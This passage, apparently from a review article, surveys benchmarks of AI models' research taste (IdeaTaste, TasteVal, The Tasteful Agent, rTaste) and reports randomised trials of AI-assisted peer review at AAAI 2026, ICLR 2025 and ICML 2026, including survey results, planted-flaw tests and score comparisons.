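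These faults would matter more if developers used the labels for training. Tong and colleagues used their citation judge to reward a second model for proposing promising ideas. Three other AI models then chose its ideas over those from the same model before this training in about four out of five comparisons. But nobody had carried out or cited the ideas, so this final test did not judge them against later results.

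*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) proposes the prestige of the journal that accepted a paper as another label for fields without checkable answers. Leading models scored near chance at predicting it. The label is available sooner than citations, but it reflects editors' and reviewers' decisions, including their disagreements and prejudices.

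### Comparing proposals with what the field did next

A community's later papers show which problems its researchers thought worth their time. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write research proposals. They then measured how much of the content of the 2026 papers the proposals had anticipated.

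The 2026 papers overlapped with each other by about 12% on the team's scale, and the AI proposals reached only 18% of that level. Agents found the human papers' problems and motivations far more often than their methods. For example, a human paper and an AI proposal both addressed the time some language models spend fetching the parts they need from slow memory. The paper retrained the model to reuse recently fetched parts, while the proposal left the model unchanged and tried to predict which parts it would need.

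A proposal that resembles no later paper may be an opportunity everyone missed, so a low score does not by itself show bad taste. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers assess 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers without labels. The reviewers rated expected success from 0 to 100. AI proposals with a human counterpart scored 54, those without one scored 47, and human papers scored about 71. The team concludes that the unmatched proposals were mostly weaker ideas rather than overlooked ones.

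That conclusion rests on experts' forecasts of success, the kind of judgement that did badly in the experiments by Si and Wen. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the AI proposals were AI-generated, which may have affected their scores. Matched and unmatched proposals received almost the same overall ratings, 39 and 38. Across models, resemblance to the field's later work was not associated with higher quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model with the highest ratings, matched among the fewest.

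Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, train a model to write research proposals, scoring each by its similarity to the closest later paper from three large machine-learning conferences. Graduate students compared the model's proposals with proposals derived from published papers, and each side won 25 times, with 10 ties. This is some evidence that the score tracks what experts like. Wang and colleagues call it a partial measure. The score can be high for a proposal that resembles a mediocre paper, and it is always low for a good direction that the field ignores.

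### Choosing the next experiment

Some choices can be judged against their results within hours because they are steps inside a project. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn give a researcher, human or AI, one of eight fixed problems and a limited amount of computing. The researcher decides which experiments to run, and the same AI programmer runs them all. Researchers are scored on how much computing they need to match the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best of the 24 paid experts' attempts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.4.

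Models in TasteVal see a score after every experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had known the method. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. Inventiveness played little part in the results, since no model or person submitted a solution with a component new to the literature. TasteVal does not measure whether a researcher can pick a problem worth solving.

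Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, tested whether models could pick the better of two directions at 502 points where an AI agent could have taken either and records show which turned out better. The best model chose correctly 59.7% of the time. An answer counts only if the model gives it again when the options are swapped, so independent guesses would score 25%. But a model that chose at random and kept the same choice after the swap would score 50%, so the best result is not far above chance.

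Accuracy depended mostly on when the deciding evidence appeared. The 14 models averaged 62% when a decisive fact was already on record and 21% when only further work could reveal it. Letting models reason for longer made no real difference. When Pan and colleagues showed human reviewers the outcomes, the reviewers agreed with the recorded answer in 170 of 172 clear verdicts, but they had evidence that did not exist when the agent had to choose.

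*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested forecasting results separately from choosing experiments. Six AI models read seven new papers and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. For each one, they set a threshold the result should pass and estimated the probability that it would. They also ranked their proposals by how worthwhile they judged them to be. Other agents then attempted every experiment, including the lowest-ranked ones.

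The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The models scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often thresholds were passed on the other papers. The models did less well at ranking experiments. A model's first choice was the most valuable of its five experiments 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick, but choosing the experiment it had written down first worked about as well. AI models also judged which experiment was most valuable, so the rankings were not checked against an actual outcome.

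The models tended to rank highly the experiments they expected to succeed, but success is a poor guide to value, since an experiment that is certain to succeed teaches nothing. Four sets of proposals included the same test of whether a model's own errors do more harm than random ones, and reviewers thought all four results supported the idea. Three of the tests met their threshold of 5 percentage points, while the fourth missed its threshold of 8. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave useful evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

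| Benchmark | What the judge does | What decides the score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Picks the better of two methods | Published test results | Whether the problem matters |
| Tong and colleagues | Picks the more cited of two papers | Citation counts | Neglected work, late recognition |
| TastyBench | Ranks papers on one topic | Speed of gaining citations | The same, and work few can reuse |
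| IdeaTaste | Writes proposals | Resemblance to later papers | Good ideas the field ignored |
| TasteVal | Chooses experiments on a fixed problem | Computing needed to match experts | Choice of problem |
| The Tasteful Agent | Picks one of two next steps | Which step turned out better | Choice of project |
| rTaste | Forecasts and ranks its own experiments | Results for forecasts, AI opinions for value | Human views of value |

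Models did well in TasteVal because they could try something, see a score and correct themselves. They did well on Tong's pairs because the differences were large and the clues were in the abstracts, and on Wen's pairs only after training on thousands of past results. They did badly where the options were close in quality or the evidence did not exist yet. IdeaTaste is harder in another way, because an agent has to produce one of the few methods that people later used, out of a great many possible ones. These tasks differ enough that a high score on one is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

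### Learning when to trust a forecast

When part of a judgement is a forecast whose outcome can be checked later, a non-expert can rely on the assistant's record of past forecasts without understanding its reasons. For example, an assistant might tell the programmer judging the proposal about monitoring AI models that there is a 70% chance the better-informed attackers will succeed at least ten percentage points more often. If the assistant's earlier 70% forecasts about similar experiments came true about 70% of the time, the programmer can use that estimate.

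Even a moderately accurate forecaster saves researchers time. Suppose exactly one of two ideas works, each takes 100 hours to try, and a researcher stops after finding the one that works. Choosing which to try first at random takes 150 hours on average. The average falls to 136 hours with a forecaster who is right 64% of the time, and to 123 hours with one who is right 77% of the time.

People can also use an assistant's record to correct its judgments. In Kanke's study, GPT-6 Astra was too optimistic about its own experiments, while Claude Fable 5.1 was too cautious. A person who knew this could adjust for it without knowing anything about the research. The adjustment would hold only for similar experiments, because accuracy can vary a lot. Wen and colleagues' system, for example, scored 77% across the whole set but 64% on the pairs they gave to experts.

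It takes about 25 scored predictions to show reliably that a forecaster with 77% accuracy does better than chance, and about 100 if the accuracy is 64%. The 43 projects in the study by Si and colleagues took about 4,400 hours of researchers' time. Small experiments take much less time now that agents can run them, and the typical one in Kanke's study took 12 minutes.

People may use the system's forecasts badly even if it has a good record. Wen's experts made their predictions without seeing the system's, so their scores do not measure how well they would predict with its help. An experimenter could show half of a group of raters the system's prediction and its past accuracy, then score everyone against the known results. Raters who always followed the system would get 64% right on those 45 pairs. Raters would do better than that only if they overruled the system on more pairs where it was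 wrong than where it was right.

### What remains after the forecasts

Better forecasts can settle only some of experts' disagreements, because a forecast can't show how much weight importance, novelty and feasibility should each get. In the discussions recorded for TASTE, differences in these weights caused almost as many disagreements as differences in expectations did.

The choice of research direction can be partly tested when each option takes little work to try. Kanke's agents attempted every proposal, and Pan's team could compare several attempts at the same task, so each option had an outcome. A laboratory could also try each option in a small experiment and find out which was the better choice. It could not do this with two projects that each need the same two researchers for four months, let alone with two research programmes that would take a decade.

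For the monitoring proposal, later events could show whether extra information helped the attackers, whether other researchers built on the result and whether companies changed their monitoring. Someone would still have to decide how much a modest improvement in monitoring is worth compared with a small chance of a much better method, and estimate what the two researchers might have found by spending the four months on something else.

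## AI reviews in working peer review

Conference organisers must accept or reject papers within months, long before citations or later work can guide them. Several have tried AI assistance on real submissions, in trials with far more participants than the laboratory experiments. But these trials had no known correct verdicts for whole papers, so they provide much more evidence of how AI changes reviews than of whether it improves verdicts.

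### One AI review for every paper

The largest trial took place at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review. The AI review appeared beside at least two human reviews, contained no score or recommendation, and did not replace any human reviewer.

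OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages.

1. Story: does the paper fill a real gap, and does the evidence support its main claim?
2. Presentation: can a researcher easily follow it?
3. Evaluations: are the comparisons, data and statistics adequate? The model could run code to check.
4. Correctness: do the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables hold up? Here too it could run code.
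5. Significance: how does the work compare with closely related papers? The model searched the web for them.

The model then combined its findings into a draft, which it criticised and revised. All the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The significance stage dealt mostly with novelty, since related papers give little evidence of how much a question matters. In that stage, the model was instructed to ignore work that had not been peer reviewed, so it could miss a precedent that existed only as a preprint.

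Authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee them submitted 5,834 survey responses, each about one human or AI review. They rated their agreement with statements about that review from −2 to 2. The table shows the AI reviews' average lead over the human reviews, with negative numbers where the human reviews did better.

| Quality of the review | Lead of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
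| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not dwelling on minor issues | −0.38 |

The survey covered nine qualities, and the AI reviews led on six. The quality missing from the table appears to be how accurately a review conveyed the paper's significance and impact, where the AI reviews had a smaller lead. Yet in the 320 usable written comments, the most common complaint about the pilot was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. These results are compatible if human reviewers also say little of value about a paper's impact. One author wrote that the AI review tended toward exhaustive checklists when it should have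 shown which problems mattered most.

The survey was voluntary, and different people rated the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews. An author whose paper has just been rejected has more reason to resent the human reviews, which came with scores, than an AI review, which did not. The AI reviews' lead was larger among authors than among reviewers and chairs, so some of it may reflect who answered.

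Only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who answered said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Almost half (46.6%) agreed that it had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Laboratory participants often relied on AI answers too much, so it may be a good sign that few reviewers reported a change, but people do not always notice what has influenced them. Because every paper received an AI review, the pilot had no comparison group and could not measure an effect on scores for any criterion.

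### Planted flaws in correctness and significance

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on planted flaws. They had a language model introduce 783 flaws, one at a time, into the text of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The table shows how often reviews from the full system and from a single prompt mentioned the flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Number | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
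| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |

The system was much better at finding flaws in correctness than in significance. The five stages helped with both, adding 15 percentage points for correctness and 19 for significance.

Some of the shortfall arose when the model put the review together. The significance stage caught 82 of the 154 significance flaws, but the finished reviews mentioned only 69. The model apparently left out some flaws it had already found, perhaps because it ranked other points higher. For correctness flaws, the count rose from 100 of 144 at the specialised stage to 110 in the finished reviews.

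Every flaw in the benchmark, even a flaw in significance, was an alteration to the text that a reader could point to. The benchmark therefore does not test whether a reviewer would notice that a sound, honest paper addresses a question nobody cares about. It also does not count false alarms. A reviewer who criticized everything would score well, and survey respondents did think that the AI reviews contained too many minor criticisms.

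Human reviewers miss planted errors too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified an inserted flaw. An assistant that finds three-quarters of such errors could therefore help trained researchers as well as novices.

### Significant criticisms of unimportant papers

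People asked to rate a whole review can favour it for being long, polite or well organised. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI models, which could open each paper's supplementary files and code. The scientists worked in the papers' fields and spent 469 hours on the task.

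They first decided whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2 and judged whether those rated above 0 had sufficient evidence. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0–2) | Good on all three |
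|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92% | 1.39 | 48% |
| Worst human | 79% | 1.30 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 50% |

All three models made incorrect criticisms more often than the best human reviewer did, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI were good with facts and people were good at judgement.

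One reason for the result may be that the models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers had no limit and averaged about nine. A reviewer limited to five will leave out minor points such as typos. Kim, Yoon and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the AI systems and average the ratings within each paper to account for the different numbers of criticisms, but averaging doesn't remove the advantage of leaving out minor points. The best human reviewers received a total of 544 ratings that were good on all three counts, about twice GPT-5.2's 259. An author might well prefer the longer human review, even though a smaller share of it was useful.

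The scientists rated the significance of each criticism, which is different from the importance of the paper. They counted a criticism as significant if addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper. For example, if a study of a trivial question uses the wrong statistical test, pointing this out is a highly significant criticism, even though correcting the test only produces a sound study of a trivial question. The result suggests that AI models can identify the flaws that matter within a paper. It is not evidence of whether they can tell which papers matter to a field.

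When two of the scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time and on its level of significance 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance, so the higher agreement on correctness disappears after this correction, as it did with conference reviewers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues prefer a different correction, Gwet's AC1, for lopsided answers like these. It was 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance.

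### Complaints a non-expert could check

The scientists' written comments show that the models made mistakes of both fact and judgement. In 37 comments, the scientists objected that a model had described something as missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting for a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction in an equation and several lines of text.

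The most common objection, made in 54 comments, was that a model lacked knowledge of the field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. A specialist replied that this was true but irrelevant, because the collaboration keeps such material inside CERN, the European physics laboratory, and nobody expects authors to publish it.

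A first-year student could refute the complaint about air pollution by searching the paper for the correction. The same student would probably accept the complaint about particle physics, which is factually right and sounds serious. Only someone who knows the field's habits could say that this complaint should not count against the paper, and a supporter of open science might still agree with GPT-5.2 that the habit is bad.

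The models were most useful when the evidence was in a file that people rarely open. GPT-5.2 compared a physics paper with its source code and found that the paper left unclear which version of a central formula the researchers had used. The specialist was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes so long. Once the model has quoted the equation and the code, a reader who knows some mathematics can compare them.

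An assistant may misread a fact that is easy to check, or judge sensibly which flaw is serious, so it is too simple to trust assistants with facts and people with judgement. A non-expert is most at risk of being misled when a complaint is accurate and its importance depends on unwritten expectations in the field.

### Three AI reviewers with similar opinions

A conference that assigns several AI reviewers to a paper may get repeated criticisms. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared reviews by humans and by three AI models from different companies. They paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper, and used a language model to judge which pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper. The criticisms matched in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers and 5% for a human and an AI reviewer.

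The sevenfold difference is partly due to length, since the AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and the human reviews about nine. Two identical lists of four criticisms match on 4 of 16 pairs, or 25%, while two identical lists of nine match on 9 of 81, or 11%. A rough correction for length reduces the difference to about threefold, which is still large.

A single AI reviewer raised 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, about as many as another human reviewer did (26%). Together, the three AI reviewers raised 46%, compared with the 61% or so expected if they had found these points independently, which is further evidence that they repeated one another.

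Replacing one human reviewer with an AI system would therefore change the variety of opinions on a paper very little, and might add new criticisms. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing any human had raised, and 82% of those were correct. Replacing all three human reviewers would narrow the range of opinions considerably. The three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that the human reviewers commented on, but often made different points about them.

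Editors normally take an objection more seriously when three reviewers make it, which is a mistake if all three share a blind spot, such as not knowing what physicists at CERN publish. One system reviewed every paper at AAAI, so if it undervalued some unfashionable approach, it would have done so across the whole conference. Human reviewers have prejudices too, but these vary more, so an unusual paper has some chance of reaching a sympathetic reader.

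### Feedback on reviews at ICLR 2025

Two randomised trials tested whether AI assistance changes the scores that reviewers give. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes a system at ICLR 2025 that commented on the reviews but not on the papers. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system could suggest making a vague complaint more specific, point to a passage that might answer a question, or ask for politer wording. The reviewer could ignore this feedback.

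Some of the suggestions concerned novelty. If a reviewer wrote only that a paper's novelty was limited, the system was instructed to ask which earlier papers were closest and how they differed from the submission. This prompts reviewers to support their judgement without giving them a verdict.

The experimenters randomly selected 22,467 of 44,831 reviews for feedback. Of the reviewers who received it, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% in the group without feedback. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the 100 reviews came from people who had adopted most of the suggestions, and the two researchers may simply have liked the extra detail.

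Thakkar and colleagues measured effects on each of the five scores that ICLR reviewers give: soundness, presentation, contribution, an overall rating and their own confidence. Contribution is the closest of these to importance and novelty. The average change did not differ significantly between the group selected for feedback and the other group on any of the five scores. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

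Feedback therefore left average soundness and contribution scores about the same. The trial was a weak test of whether assistance can improve these scores, because only about one in six reviewers who received feedback revised a review because of it. If those reviewers had changed a score by 0.3 points on average, the average change across everyone who received feedback would have been about 0.05. The feedback also contained little about the papers themselves. Most of it was about making the wording clearer. The system seldom pointed out misunderstandings, because its designers had instructed it to do so only when it was certain.

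Reviewers who revised after receiving feedback were more likely to lower their soundness score and to become more confident than those who did not revise. Because they chose to revise, they may have been more careful reviewers to begin with, so this does not show that feedback makes people stricter about correctness.

### Permission to use AI at ICML 2026

In 2026, ICML tested letting reviewers use language models for help with the papers themselves. Kim, Deng and colleagues report that the conference had two policies, one of which banned language models throughout reviewing. The other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their writing, but not to assess quality or significance, find strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review.

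The organisers took 16,877 papers whose authors were willing to accept either policy and randomly moved a tenth of them to the ban. Average scores, on a scale from 1 to 6, were 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 when reviewers could use AI. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. In a second comparison, the organisers randomly assigned reviewers to a policy and looked at 940 papers reviewed by both groups. The average scores differed by 0.002, and the data rule out an average difference much larger than 0.07 in either direction.

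In an anonymous survey after the trial, 22.5% of reviewers who were banned from using a language model admitted to using one, as did 91.5% of those who were allowed to. Of the reviewers with permission, 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy explicitly forbade. The trial therefore compared less AI use with more. Kim, Deng and colleagues argue that disobedience alone cannot explain the tiny effects, since many reviewers did change their behaviour.

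They compared overall scores, without separate results for correctness, importance or novelty. Assistance could have made reviewers stricter about errors and more generous about contributions, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Scores could also have become more accurate without changing the average, for example if assistance led reviewers to raise the scores of ten underrated papers by a point and lower those of ten overrated papers by a point.

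Earlier evidence suggested that AI use inflates scores. Kim, Yoon and colleagues cite reports that this happened when reviewers used AI indiscriminately. Żurawicki and colleagues had five models write complete reviews of 1,000 machine-learning papers, and the models' ratings were higher, less varied and more confident than people's. A reviewer who copied such a rating would presumably give a higher score. The ICML policy forbade copying ratings, which may be why scores did not rise there.

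The trial also suggests that reviewers' own impressions of AI's benefits are unreliable. Among those who used AI, 57% said it had increased their confidence in their evaluation and 76% said it had improved their reviews. But among reviewers of the same papers, those allowed to use AI reported no more confidence than those forbidden to use it. The senior researchers overseeing the process rated the two groups' reviews equally good.

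In the comparison of papers, those researchers rated reviews slightly higher when AI was allowed, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. These reviews were 7% longer, and adjusting for length halved the difference.

### Experts, students and the next trials

The reviewers in these trials were mostly trained researchers. About 36% of those who answered the ICML survey had no doctorate, but many of these were doctoral students who already reviewed papers in their own field. They knew far more about machine learning than the programmer judging a proposal on AI monitoring, so background knowledge from an assistant probably helps them less than it would help a non-expert. The small effects at ICML therefore do not rule out larger effects for non-experts, who might also be less willing than the AAAI reviewers to disregard an AI review.

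Kim, Deng and colleagues also describe three newer experiments, including two that were still under way in September 2026 and had no results yet for any criterion. At NeurIPS 2026, reviewers who volunteer are randomly assigned to work without AI, with a model they can use freely, or with a model that provides structured help. The Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing is comparing several AI review systems by showing their reviews only to authors, after the authors have replied to the human reviewers. The NeurIPS experiment could show whether AI help affects judgements of soundness and significance differently, if the organisers analyse them separately.

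The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has limited its experiment with AI reviewers to assessing soundness. It tested several on this task and is putting one into use for it. This fits what reviewers at ICML said they wanted. Most approved of using AI to understand a paper or find related work, but far fewer wanted it to assess originality and significance.
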